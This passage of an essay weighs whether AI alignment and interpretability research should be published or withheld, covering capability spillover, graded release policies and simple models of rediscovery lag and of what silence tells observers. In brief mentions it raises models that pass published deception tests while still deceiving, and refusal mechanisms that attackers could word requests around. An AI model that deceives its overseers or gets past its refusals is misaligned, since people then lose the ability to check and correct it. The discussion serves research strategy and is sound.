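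Chan is also the commenter who argued that alignment researchers have a greater need for criticism, and Bostrom's paper makes a similar argument. Bostrom first notes that keeping a system secret stops outside experts from making it safer, but it also stops them from making it more powerful. He then gives a reason to think that secrecy hinders safety more. People probably find it easier to fool themselves about how safe their system is than about how capable it is, because experience corrects mistakes about capability more often. So if developers tend to be optimistic, outsiders will improve their judgement of safety more than of capability. He compares this to a dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which the researchers closest to the work argued with epidemiologists from a neighbouring field.

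Bostrom adds that outsiders may choose to work on safety more often than insiders do, because safety benefits everybody and outsiders have less to gain from a more powerful product. He isn't sure of this, as outsiders might find performance work more fun or a better way to show off their skill. If a group is exceptionally altruistic, outsiders would be less likely than its members to work on safety, because the average outsider would care less about it. Many alignment researchers would say their group is exceptionally altruistic, but Bostrom warns that most groups will believe this about themselves whether or not it is true, which makes it a convenient reason for keeping their work away from critics.

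Researchers can still publish alignment ideas in stages. Chan recommends that they form high-trust groups, such as research organisations, share results there first, and think about possible side effects before releasing the results more widely. Such a group can provide some of the criticism an isolated researcher lacks, but not the kind Bostrom has in mind, which comes from people who don't share the group's assumptions.

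### Tools that improve because people use them

In a comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a 2023 post by Soares, the LessWrong user 1a3orn argues that interpretability research is partly meant to produce tools, and that tools become good when people use them. 1a3orn therefore thinks it is wrong to picture interpretability as a search for one decisive insight, which a small group could find in secret. People who think secrecy does little harm often picture alignment research that way.

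Cars and guns both went through many changes to reach their modern forms. 1a3orn's most relevant example is PyTorch, a free, open-source library for building neural networks, which got better because thousands of people contributed to it. Some rewrote large parts, while others complained, added an option or corrected a line of the documentation. 1a3orn says that closing interpretability research might do no tremendous harm if the field needs one big insight, but would do far more if it needs an excellent software package that everybody who uses PyTorch also uses to look inside their models.

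1a3orn accepts that the tools would probably help capabilities too, but would still prefer a world five years from now in which developers have them. In that world, capabilities are six months further along, but developers can look inside their models fairly easily and do so routinely. In the other world, capabilities are six months behind and nobody has the tools. 1a3orn concedes that the picture of many small improvements might be wrong, and that the truth must be some mixture of that picture and its alternative.

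The six months is a guess, but in this example an opponent of publication has to claim that six months of delay is worth more than widespread inspection of AI systems. People will find that hard to accept if they expect the tools to detect a model that is deceiving its developers, and will prefer the delay if they expect the tools never to be able to do this.

The comparison with cars has a weakness, though, because a driver notices when a car breaks down, but an engineer may not notice when an interpretability tool gives a plausible but false account of why a model did something. Users will also improve a tool for the jobs they do most. Another commenter on the same post noted that a tool for finding faults in a model is useful for almost anything one might do with the model. If most users are trying to make better products, their ten thousand small fixes may produce a very good tool for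 that purpose. Finding out whether the tool can also catch a system that is hiding something would take separate effort.

It is also unclear whether the spillover would be small. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, sustained study of attention has already led to "numerous fundamental improvements." (Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each piece of the input affects the processing of the others.) The essay defines interpretability more broadly than most people in the field do, counting informal analyses that draw on intuition and trial and error. Still, it recommends actively looking for methods that lead from analysis to improvement. Chan's presumption that research mostly serves its own purpose is little reassurance when researchers are trying to improve the models.

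Some people who favour publication reply that capability gains of this kind are less dangerous than others, because models that developers improve by understanding them may be easier to understand than models improved by scale and guesswork. That would be an advantage, but it might not last. Other developers can take an efficient, well-understood design and modify it by trial and error until nobody understands it. A system may also be hard to understand even if each of its components is clear.

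### Recruits and universities

Alignment also needs more people, and closed research makes it harder to find them. One commenter on Leake's post asked how researchers could establish themselves if nobody published. Students without connections need publications to get jobs at research organisations, and academics need them for their careers. Bostrom describes the same incentive on the capabilities side, where AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish. He thinks this probably matters most to the most talented young researchers, who gain the most from showing what they can do. A closed alignment field would have to compete for those people with any areas of AI research that stayed open.

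Another commenter, who thought the existing habits of publishing safety research were mostly fine, argued that academics' support had been important for AI policy and that the field would lose much of it if it stopped publishing. The commenter also doubted that longer timelines gained this way would be worth much, because extra years help only if people do something useful with them, and far less useful research would get done if everyone worried about catastrophic risk stopped publishing.

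The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda takes a similar view of his own field. He wants it to be large, with many members from universities and from outside the alignment community, and he accepts that some of them will be excited about making AI more capable. He considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard and thinks trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people. He does think authors should ask whether a result would directly help capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models. But he thinks such results usually come from poorly chosen projects, so he cares more about what people choose to study than about what they publish.

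A researcher at the University of Melbourne argued for recruiting academics to work on alignment, since they will publish something anyway and it might as well be alignment research. The researcher had colleagues who published many papers on capabilities and would work on alignment if they found it interesting or it brought them status.

Converting them would also change the headcount Greenblatt relies on. If 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment, and 50 move from the first group to the second, the alignment workforce grows by 50% while the capabilities workforce shrinks by 5%. Even if the converts were only half as useful in their new field, alignment would gain the equivalent of 25% more workers.

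Researchers who move from capabilities to alignment may bring their old interests with them. The Melbourne researcher expected these converts to drift towards research that serves both alignment and capabilities, and a critic of open interpretability called the pursuit of academic prestige "drinking from a poisoned well." Academics who work on capabilities will give the most credit to the alignment research that helps them most. The field could then grow quickly while less and less of its work concerned alignment. Nanda shares this concern and would be sad if high status in the field came from making models better rather than understanding them, so he wants experienced members to set its standards while it is still small.

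Recruitment, however, requires a field that outsiders can see, but no particular result has to be public. An organisation could attract students by publishing nearly everything and still withhold the rare paper that would greatly advance capabilities.

### What outsiders can't study

Withholding capability ideas also hinders alignment, because alignment researchers use them too. leogao thinks it is extremely valuable for alignment researchers to understand in depth how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI, even if they disagree. They also need to know what they are trying to align. Bostrom considers the possibility that an adequate control method will depend on the details of the system, so that nobody can invent part of the method until the rest of the system is highly developed. If the developer keeps those details secret, only its own staff can do that work. They may be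 few and in a hurry, and Bostrom thinks they are the people most likely to misjudge how safe their system is.

He recommends partial openness, in which a project lets outsiders contribute to its safety work and supervise its plans and goals but doesn't publish its algorithms and code. For example, a developer might let outside researchers test an unreleased model without telling them how it trained the model. These tests would catch many kinds of bad behaviour, but they would help less in working out why the model behaves badly, since the explanation may lie in the training method, which the developer has good reason to keep secret.

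## The case for publishing now and closing the research later

How much an alignment idea also advances capabilities may depend on how good the research is. A crude tool for looking inside a neural network won't do much to align the network or make it more capable, while a very good one might do both. If so, researchers could be right to publish today and still need to stop later.

Soares takes this view of interpretability. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guesses that the field is not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thinks interpretability is some of the best research on which many people can make incremental progress, so it benefits from recruitment, which closing the research would hinder.

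Soares expects this to change if the field does well. To make a real difference to humanity's chances, researchers would have to understand AI systems far better than they do now. He thinks they would start finding serious capability improvements before they understood enough to save anyone, and would need to stop publishing openly before then. The argument depends on that order, because if the safety benefits came first, researchers could keep publishing until the systems were safe.

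Soares grants that secrecy slows research and that publication could in principle shorten timelines and still improve the odds, though he suspects it doesn't. He tells people who want more secrecy to worry first about the capabilities research that others are openly publishing. His main aim was to keep it acceptable to say there are reasons to close even interpretability research.

### One tech tree

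Bushnaq gives a reason to expect the capability gains first. He thinks alignment and capabilities belong to one "tech tree," a strategy-game term for a chart of which inventions lead to which others. He says quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a branch for nuclear bombs and a branch for reactors, and he doubts that the theory of neural networks divides into a branch for building powerful AI and a branch for aiming it. He expects aiming it to be harder, so anyone who solves alignment will probably have worked out most of what goes into powerful AI along the way, perhaps by accident.

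Bushnaq has a demanding standard for how well researchers need to understand a network. They should be able to write a language model by hand in the programming language C that is about as good as OpenAI's early model GPT-2, without any numerical optimisation. At present, a computer produces such models by adjusting a huge number of values until the predictions improve. He says developers found the current designs mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork," and he sees little sign that these designs are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. People who understood a model well enough to write it themselves could probably build a much better one.

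Defenders of publication often point out that interpretability has contributed very little to capabilities so far. Bushnaq agrees, but thinks this is because interpretability is still "really bad," and says it hardly helps alignment either. Nanda views the record similarly. He expects the effects on alignment and capabilities to be fairly well correlated if the field succeeds, though he still considers the work far better on balance than most capabilities research. If interpretability stays this bad, he thinks people should do something else.

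The earlier example, with dangerous AI 120 months away and a working alignment method 132 months away, shows why someone with Bushnaq's view would want to close the research rather than abandon it. Suppose good interpretability lets any field that has it work a fifth faster. If alignment researchers publish it, their method arrives after 110 months, but dangerous AI arrives after 100. If they keep it among themselves, dangerous AI still takes 120 months, so they finish in time. Even if secrecy took away half of their speed-up, they would finish by month 120, since 132 / 1.1 = 120. But while the tools are too weak to help capabilities researchers, secrecy only slows alignment research down.

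Bushnaq has since raised the same problem about AI systems that help with research. He asked what would prevent people from using these systems to speed up capabilities just as much as safety if developers stopped them from producing plausible nonsense. The gap between capabilities and safety might then stay the same or grow, and the world would have less time to react.

One commenter doubted that interpretability deserves any special caution. Many people are trying to improve training performance and find it hard, so people who aren't trying are unlikely to do it by accident. The commenter said that a physicist with a specific reason to think fission could produce a bomb should perhaps keep quiet, but that withholding physics in general because it might vaguely help bomb-makers would achieve almost nothing.

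Bushnaq's position is also hard to test. If a clean record shows only that the tools are weak, a clean record can't reassure him until the tools are strong, when it may be too late. But his view implies that as the tools improve, uses for capabilities should appear at about the same pace as uses for safety, and researchers can watch for that.

### Whether the moment has come

Interpretability still fell far short of Bushnaq's standard in 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for studying a network's internal mechanisms and conclude that most of them scale poorly. In one method, researchers train a simplified stand-in for the model and then analyse the stand-in. This can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, and the survey describes it as intractable for the largest models. Astral Codex Ten's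 *The Story So Far* describes how a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, such maps of a model's features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

Barez and colleagues expect the gap between what models can do and what researchers can analyse to widen as long as capabilities grow faster than researchers can scale their tools. If so, the time to close the research might never come, and following Soares's position would mean continuing to publish.

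But a method can be useful for capabilities without giving anyone close to a full understanding of the model. Goodfire's *Intentional design* explains that the interpretability company aims to use its techniques to guide how models develop. In Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's leaders discuss its first demonstration, which trains a detector for made-up answers and then rewards the model based on the detector's findings. They call such techniques immature and say people probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet. Still, a model that makes up fewer answers is a better product as well as a more honest one, and nobody needs to be able to write a model by hand to train it this way. Capability gains may therefore arrive gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop publishing.

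### Graded release

In April 2023, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to direct the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had already set out a more detailed version of Chan's advice to publish in stages. They proposed that researchers decide project by project, sharing work with everyone if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and first with a small number of trusted people and organisations if it had a lot.

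They describe several steps between secrecy and full publicity. An author can send a private document to a few colleagues, post on a forum where most readers care about alignment, put a paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a large conference. They argue that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community, so an author can often get much of it without reaching the widest audience. However, a forum post may spread further than intended. Nanda's work on how small networks suddenly learn to generalise spread through academic interpretability after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

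Hobbhahn and Chan consider fundamental insights the riskiest, because they can change how people design and train networks. They think methods that only detect something inside a model are safer, and new examples of a known kind of mechanism are safer still. They advise authors who are unsure to ask someone more senior, and tell beginners without a mentor not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to do a lot of harm.

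They also think a small number of publications will account for most of the effect, so a few minor papers that did no damage should not reassure authors. If, for illustration, one paper in a hundred were seriously harmful, a group that published 20 would have about an 82% chance of publishing no harmful ones, and a group that published 69 would still have about a 50% chance. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that the benefits are just as uneven. One of their examples is superposition, the way a network packs more concepts into its neurons than it has neurons. A breakthrough there could greatly improve our understanding of language models, but might also cut the cost of running transformers tenfold. Nanda thinks superposition is worth studying despite the spillover.

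Some reasons for holding work back have nothing to do with capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan want to keep some tests for deception in reserve because they worry that developers will train their models against any published test. The models might then pass the test while deceiving people in ways it doesn't cover. Barez and colleagues note that a detailed account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers word requests to get past the refusal. They advise researchers to publish such a weakness only after the developer has had a chance to fix it. But they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research in general, because openness lets outsiders check results and discover failures.

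A delay of that kind can be short because it ends when the developer has fixed the model. A capability insight has no flaw to fix, so an author who withholds one has no obvious date for releasing it.

Apollo Research announced a graded release policy in 2023, under which each project is public, private (open to all staff and perhaps some outsiders) or secret (open only to selected people). New projects start as secret, and anyone who wants to widen access must justify it. By default, the director decides after consulting whoever proposed the project. Apollo widens access in small steps because it can't reverse a publication, but it also promises to actively try to publish whatever it considers safe. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) keeps secrecy as the default. In January 2025 Bushnaq was still openly posting interpretability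 research, including a paper on Apollo's website, so projects that start as secret need not stay secret.

### How researchers could share in private

An organisation can do this with its own staff, but Soares wants to include people who work elsewhere. He proposes a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. In one of the opinions that Hobbhahn and Chan collected, he says that if he had "magic coordination powers," he would create a large interpretability community on these terms, closed to outsiders. Because no such community exists, he accepts open publication for now.

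A commenter on Soares's post suggested that researchers "go dark" once they feel they are making progress, and work only with people who have signed non-disclosure agreements, either legally binding or based on honour. The proposal also included central lists of trusted people and organisations, common rules for handling material at different security levels, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient but hoped somebody would start trying it immediately. Bushnaq also wants at least the habits and honour-based agreements in place early, because setting them up near the end will take time when researchers have the least to spare.

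The interpretability critic James Payor imagined a version of LessWrong where authors choose their readers, along with legal documents that forbid using a work for capabilities without its author's permission. He admitted he couldn't visualise this working, and that for want of better ideas he mostly meant keeping results within one research group. Another forum author considered a central authority that would collect important ideas and decide who needed to see them, but gave up on it as a general system because it would have to judge early, speculative ideas and work out which researcher needed which one. Instead, the author suggested publishing some capability insights in alignment jargon so dense that only people who knew the safety literature could follow them, though somebody might rewrite them in plain language.

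An honour-based agreement takes little effort to set up, but its members can't easily tell who has broken it. If a company's next model improves, outsiders may never learn whether the idea behind the improvement came from a leak or from the company's own staff.

### Closing a field that grew up in the open

Bushnaq, like MIRI, doubts that researchers can tell in advance how much an insight will help capabilities, which makes it hard to know when to stop publishing. A group that waits for clear evidence of danger has probably already published the ideas that make it possible, but one that closes early may accept the drawbacks of secrecy for years to protect tools that never become good enough to matter. Before releasing each new tool, a group could privately try to improve a small model with it. This might reveal the tool's direct uses, but not the ideas that others later build on it, and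 it would involve some capabilities research.

The field may also have grown too large to close. The students and academics who joined because they could publish have not promised to stop, and one group that carries on can release what the others withhold. Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression also applies, since outsiders who see a productive field suddenly stop publishing may guess that it has found something. Starting graded release early reduces this problem, because outsiders can infer little from a private project at an organisation that has always had some.

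Payor would rather recruit people through invitation-only workshops. He admires Anthropic's work on how transformers compute, but thinks publishing it was probably harmful. Nanda was surprised that Payor saw so little benefit in publishing it, because work that good can draw many researchers into interpretability.

In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, a commenter described Anthropic as the largest publisher of interpretability research at the time and noted that it had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. If its interpretability team stopped publishing, safety researchers elsewhere would lose access to the results, but colleagues who build Anthropic's models could still read them. Those colleagues could use the findings even if, as another commenter thought, such teams choose their own research directions almost entirely.

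Closing the field also cuts off developers just when the research becomes useful to them. A commenter asked whether researchers who invent a tool that explains every mechanism in a neural network should publish it. A defender of publication was unsure, because they thought the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up more of it, and such a tool would leave little to do. But developers would still need the tool to inspect their systems. A closed group of researchers would have to give it to them privately, and developers are the people best placed to use it for capabilities.

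### Work too risky to publish

Some researchers, including Nanda, think an author who faces this problem has usually made a mistake earlier. Nanda cares more about the choice of project than the decision to publish. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper agrees that it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish, since it could be misused or imitated. When somebody does have to do it, he wants it to be people who won't profit from it.

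This advice is sensible for risks that an author can foresee. It helps less with surprises. For example, someone studying how a network stores facts might notice a more efficient way to train it. The advice also assumes that safer projects of similar value exist, which Bushnaq's idea of a single tech tree gives reason to doubt. If he is right, researchers who avoid all risky work will have tools too weak for alignment.

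Casper says many methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, and that it may be especially important to publish these. Because they reduce performance, they are unlikely to shorten timelines, but developers also won't be eager to use them.

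## How the answer depends on what a single idea changes

Greenblatt compared whole fields, but an author has to decide about one idea at a time. A simple model, made for this reference using only invented numbers, can show what that decision depends on.

In the model, things go well if somebody solves alignment before dangerous AI arrives. An idea raises a field's rate of progress by a fraction *r*. If its author keeps it private, the field waits *L* years (the rediscovery lag) until somebody else finds and uses it. Publishing lets the field progress at the higher rate during those years, which saves roughly *r* × *L* years. The author should publish if publishing saves more time for alignment than for capabilities.

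Suppose an alignment idea raises the rate of alignment progress by 20%, and nobody else would have found it for two years. Publishing it saves alignment researchers 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 years, or about five months. The idea also raises the rate of capabilities progress by 1%, but capabilities researchers would have gone without the part that helps them for only six months. Publishing therefore saves them 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 years, or about two days, so the author should publish.

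To reverse this conclusion, the spillover would have to save capabilities researchers more than 0.4 years. If they would have found it within six months anyway, it would have to speed up their whole field by 80% according to the formula, or by 200% according to an exact calculation, because the formula is only accurate for small speed-ups. If the speed-up stayed at 1%, they would have to need 40 years to find the spillover themselves. But if the spillover would take as long to rediscover as the alignment idea itself, a speed-up of 20% would be enough.

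Few ideas speed up a field by 20%, and a smaller spillover into capabilities is enough to outweigh a weaker alignment idea. An idea that speeds up alignment research by 1% and would take others six months to find saves only about two days, so speeding up capabilities by the same amount would cancel the gain. However, an idea that does the work of one researcher adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.1% to a field of 1,000, which is why Greenblatt's headcount favors publishing.

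An idea also has to be used to change anything. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a forum discussion of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, one commenter brings up Gregor Mendel. Scientists neglected his laws of heredity for decades, until several of them rediscovered the laws. The lag was very long, but *r* was close to zero because hardly anyone used the laws in the meantime. An alignment method that developers probably won't adopt has a low expected *r* for the same reason.

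How much a month matters depends on how close the race is. Suppose alignment could be finished anywhere from ten years too late to ten years early, with every value equally likely. Each month gained then adds 1/240, or about 0.4 percentage points, to the chance of success. The alignment idea adds two percentage points, and its spillover subtracts 0.025. If alignment is certain to come 30 years too late, neither changes the chance of success.

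The same test applies to capability ideas. An idea that speeds up capabilities by 5% for a year and does nothing for alignment brings dangerous AI forward by 18 days, so its author should keep it private.

### Four cases

The likely size of *r* depends on how a field advances. In a smooth field, progress consists of many small steps. Say a good idea there speeds up progress by 0.1% and would take others a year to find, so publishing it saves about nine hours. In an insight-driven field, a few ideas account for much of the progress. Say a good idea there speeds up progress by 20% and would take others two years to find, so publishing it saves 146 days. Suppose also that an alignment idea helps capabilities a tenth as much as a good capability idea does.

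| Capabilities progress | Alignment progress | Alignment time saved by publishing an alignment idea | Capabilities time saved by its spillover | Delay gained by withholding a capability idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smooth | 9 hours | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
| Smooth | Insight-driven | 146 days | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
| Insight-driven | Insight-driven | 146 days | 15 days | 146 days |
| Insight-driven | Smooth | 9 hours | 15 days | 146 days |

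Publishing alignment ideas is the better choice in every case except the last, where the spillover is 40 times the benefit. Someone could easily arrive at that case by combining views that people in this debate hold. Bushnaq thought superintelligence might need only one hacky change, which would make capabilities insight-driven, while 1a3orn expects interpretability tools to improve through thousands of small fixes. Someone who believes both has a reason to keep even modest alignment ideas private.

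But in that case it is much too strong to assume that every alignment idea has a tenth of the effect of a good capability idea, because that would mean each small fix to a tool contains a tenth of a breakthrough. More plausibly, nearly all such fixes contain no part of one and a few contain a whole one. If one fix in 400 gives capabilities researchers a breakthrough that saves them 146 days, the expected harm from publishing a fix is about nine hours, the same as the benefit. If only one in 4,000 does, authors should publish.

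Alignment and capability ideas differ most when alignment progress depends on new insights and capability progress does not. Withholding an alignment idea then delays alignment research by months, while publishing a capability idea speeds up capability research by only a few hours.

When insights drive progress in both fields, withholding a good capability idea and publishing a good alignment idea are each worth months, but whether to publish alignment ideas depends on whether the big ones also greatly advance capabilities. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a forum essay against withholding research, agrees with Bushnaq that they do. It concludes that researchers who avoid work with implications for capabilities will avoid the work that might lead to progress. This is a good argument against avoiding such work altogether, but a weaker one for publishing it, because an insight that speeds up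 both fields equally, and would take both equally long to rediscover, leaves the gap between them about the same.

When both fields are smooth, publishing an alignment idea gains about eight hours on balance, so an individual author can reasonably stop worrying about whether to publish. But if a thousand authors each gain eight hours, together they gain about eleven months, so the choice still matters for a research organisation or a forum that sets the habits of many authors.

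### Smooth progress does not make ideas replaceable

In his exchange with Bushnaq, jacob_cannell argued that others would already have thought of any simple hack, and that progress in deep learning is completely smooth. These are separate claims in the model, the first about the lag, *L*, and the second mostly about the size of each step, *r*.

If every idea is replaceable at once, *L* is zero, and so is *r* × *L*, however good the idea. A method that doubles the rate of capabilities progress does no harm if ten other people would post it the same afternoon, so there is no reason to keep it secret. As Bushnaq pointed out, this is not a reason to keep alignment ideas secret instead. Their spillover is replaceable too, so publishing them has no benefit and does no harm.

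Progress can be smooth even when the lag is long, though. Imagine a field that advances through a thousand small ideas a year. In one version of this field, several teams find each idea within the same week. In another, each idea has a single discoverer, and nobody else would have found it for ten years. A graph of the field's progress looks equally smooth in both, because no single idea is large enough to show. The difference appears only when people withhold their ideas. If half the discoverers did so, somebody else would usually publish within days in the first version, but in the second the field would soon advance at about half its former speed.

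Outside measures can also miss a great deal of work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the percentage of its chips' theoretical computing speed that a company uses when it trains a model. As chips become faster and the company divides the work among them more aggressively, its engineers may need many innovations just to keep that percentage from falling. If it stays the same from one year to the next, they appear to have made no progress. An unchanged percentage also doesn't show whether other engineers would have come up with the same innovations.

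When progress consists of many small and irreplaceable contributions, each one has a small effect, but the ratio of its benefit to its harm can stay the same. If the alignment idea from the first example were divided into 200 equal parts with the same lags, each part would save alignment about 17.5 hours and capabilities about 13 minutes. The ratio would still be 80 to 1, so each author should publish. Likewise, if an idea speeds up capabilities more than alignment, dividing it among 200 authors makes each author less responsible, but each would still be wrong to publish. In this respect, Leake is right to insist that small harms count.

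It is hard to tell how much later someone else would have made even a famous discovery. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* suggests that nobody else was close to Claude Shannon's information theory, since the nearest earlier work was 20 years old and lacked the core ideas. A commenter replied that the field may have been ripe and that Shannon may have published before his competitors could. Even if all the experts in a small field say they were nowhere near a discovery, they can't know that one of their students wouldn't have made it a year later. The commenter would be more convinced if a lost proof turned up in an antique shop 40 years later and mathematicians immediately hailed it as a major advance, but nobody can run that test on an idea before deciding whether to publish it.

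Some authors avoid the problem by waiting. One reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* describes an idea that, if true, people will inevitably discover while building AGI. The commenter would not publish such an idea, might keep thinking about it privately, and would discuss it freely once somebody else had published it. The commenter called this "a clear win," but in the model it is a win only if the spillover is larger than the alignment benefit. Certain rediscovery limits the harm of publishing and the harm of waiting equally. If others would find the idea in two years and then use it for both purposes, *L* is two years on both sides and cancels out, so the choice depends only on which field the idea speeds up more. Private work would strengthen the case for waiting, because alignment would get some of the benefit in the meantime.

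### Rare, large spillovers

So far the spillover has had a known size. Authors are more likely to face a small chance of something much worse.

Suppose publishing an alignment idea would save alignment research ten days. In 99 cases out of 100, it would also bring dangerous AI forward by two days. In the remaining case, somebody would read the paper, see how to train far more capable models, and bring dangerous AI forward by three years. On average, publishing would bring dangerous AI forward by 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,095, or about 13 days, and nearly 11 of those come from the rare case. Because 13 days is more than the ten saved, the author should keep the idea private, even though publishing it would almost certainly turn out well.

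The same rare disaster doesn't change the verdict on the idea that saves five months, because its probability would have to be about 13% before the expected harm exceeded the benefit. A small risk of a large spillover is therefore a stronger reason to withhold modest alignment ideas than excellent ones, unless excellent ideas are also more dangerous. People who share Bushnaq's view that both fields belong to one tech tree will expect excellent ideas to be more dangerous.

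The possible harm is also limited, because nobody can bring dangerous AI forward by three years if it is only one year away. With a year left, the expected loss in the example falls to between five and six days, and the idea that saves ten days is again worth publishing. For a similar reason, MIRI worries less about its deep theoretical ideas if timelines are short.

Large benefits can be just as rare as large harms, and counting only the harms would decide the answer in advance. If the ten-day idea also has a 1% chance of saving alignment three years, its expected benefit rises to about 21 days and the author should publish. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggests that frightened people may count only the harms. In the discussion below the essay, its author says they find it plausible that a paper might indirectly shorten timelines, but are suspicious of equally indirect ways it might improve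 safety. Authors who are proud of their work could make the opposite mistake. Since nobody has good figures for either kind of rare event, people can reach almost any conclusion by choosing which events to imagine.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a month of delay to dangerous AI is worth the same as a month saved on alignment. That is right only if researchers use the extra month as productively as any other. If much of alignment research has to wait for systems that don't exist yet, a month of delay now may be worth half as much, which would double the spillover needed to reverse the conclusion. Someone who expects governments to use the time as well might count each month of delay as three, which would lower the threshold in the first example from 80% to about 27%.

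Serial work also complicates the answer, because more researchers or better tools may not speed it up. Suppose alignment requires experiments followed by theoretical steps that nobody can hurry, and each half takes the same amount of time. An idea that speeds up the experiments by 20% speeds up the whole by only about 9%. Over two years, it saves about two months, instead of the five it would save if all the work sped up by 20%. If the two halves run in parallel and the theory takes longer, the idea saves no time, which is the situation Soares fears.

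Capabilities research has serial steps too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot factory where engineers are trying to speed up production. However many engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, sees the same limit in AI research, where training runs consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each experiment shorter.

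This weakens the case for secrecy where an idea's spillover only gives capabilities researchers more labor or more experiments. An idea that removes a step they have to wait for is more dangerous than its size suggests. Trammell adds that better tools can raise the limit, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly such tools improve.

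Automated research would also change the rediscovery lag, probably shortening it most for ideas that a long, systematic search can find and less for those that require an unusual way of looking at the problem. A company running a million copies of an AI researcher might still not find a withheld idea quickly, because the copies could all overlook it. Trammell points out that copies of one model have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

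### What silence tells an observer

Secrecy also affects people who have no ideas to publish, because they judge the danger by what others say. Leake warned that withheld arguments make the public debate too reassuring, and jacob_cannell replied that hopeful arguments might be withheld too. Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a probability, shows when the two omissions cancel out.

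Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance of living in a bad world, where dangerous AI is easy to build and hard to align, and a 50% chance of living in a good world, where it is hard to build and easy to align. Researchers in the bad world have an 80% chance of finding a frightening argument, such as a short list of solvable problems standing between them and superintelligence, and a 20% chance of finding a hopeful one, such as a promising alignment method. In the good world, these chances are reversed. The observer sees neither argument.

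If everybody publishes what they find, the observer learns nothing from this double silence. Its probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the bad world and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the good one, so the chance of the bad world stays at 50%.

Now suppose that researchers withhold 90% of the frightening arguments and publish all the hopeful ones. In the bad world, the chance that no frightening argument appears is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and the chance that no hopeful one appears is still 0.8, so the chance that neither kind appears is 0.736. In the good world, these chances are 0.98, 0.2 and 0.196. The probability of the bad world is therefore 0.736 / (0.736 + 0.196), or about 79%. The absence of frightening arguments is now very weak evidence for the good world, and the absence of hopeful ones is still evidence for the bad world because researchers had no reason to hide them.

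| Frightening arguments withheld | Hopeful arguments withheld | Correct probability of the bad world when neither is public |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 79% |
| 90% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 42% |

An observer who assumes that everyone publishes will always estimate 50%. If researchers hide only frightening arguments, this observer can only err by being too calm. A frightening argument that gets out is as strong as it would have been without secrecy, because withholding makes it ten times less likely to appear in either world. If researchers hide both frightening and reassuring arguments, the observer may be too calm or too alarmed, depending on which kind they hide more. The omissions cancel in this example only because the numbers are symmetrical. Secrecy about alignment ideas would therefore be an unreliable way to make the public debate more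 balanced.

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove a general version of the first step. Suppose someone doesn't know how many good arguments exist for a claim. If the existence of more arguments would make the claim more probable, and would also make the person less likely to have found none, then finding none should lower their confidence in the claim. Secrecy weakens the link between how many arguments exist and how many the person finds. If researchers published no frightening arguments at all, their silence would not be evidence of safety.

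Eva and Hartmann also warn that the same reasoning works for the opposite claim. A person who notices the lack of arguments for something but ignores the lack of arguments against it is usually guilty of "selective epistemic vision," a mistake both optimists and pessimists about AI can make. An optimist may point out that nobody has published a recipe for superintelligence, and a pessimist that nobody has published a solution to alignment. Each needs to consider the other's point too, and how likely people would have been to publish such a recipe or solution if they had one.

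Observers can correct for secrecy if they know about it. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates this with a coin biased two to one towards either heads or tails. A reporter flips it ten times and truthfully says that flips four, six and nine came up heads. A listener can interpret this report correctly if they know how the reporter chose which flips to mention. If the reporter chose those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is only 6%.

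Researchers who withhold ideas can therefore do less damage to the public debate by announcing their policy. An organisation that says it keeps most results private, as MIRI did, gives observers a reason not to read much into its silence, without revealing any particular result or even saying that it has a frightening one. When individuals quietly decide not to post something, observers don't know to make the same allowance.

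The rediscovery lag is also harder to estimate when companies keep ideas secret. An author who finds no public trace of her idea may conclude that she is years ahead, when several companies have been secretly using it for months. Publishing would then give those companies no new capability, though it could still help their rivals catch up.

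## Whether AI progress turns on single ideas

Several measures of AI progress give a rough idea of how large the important steps were, but it is much harder to learn how soon somebody else would have taken them.

### Many small steps

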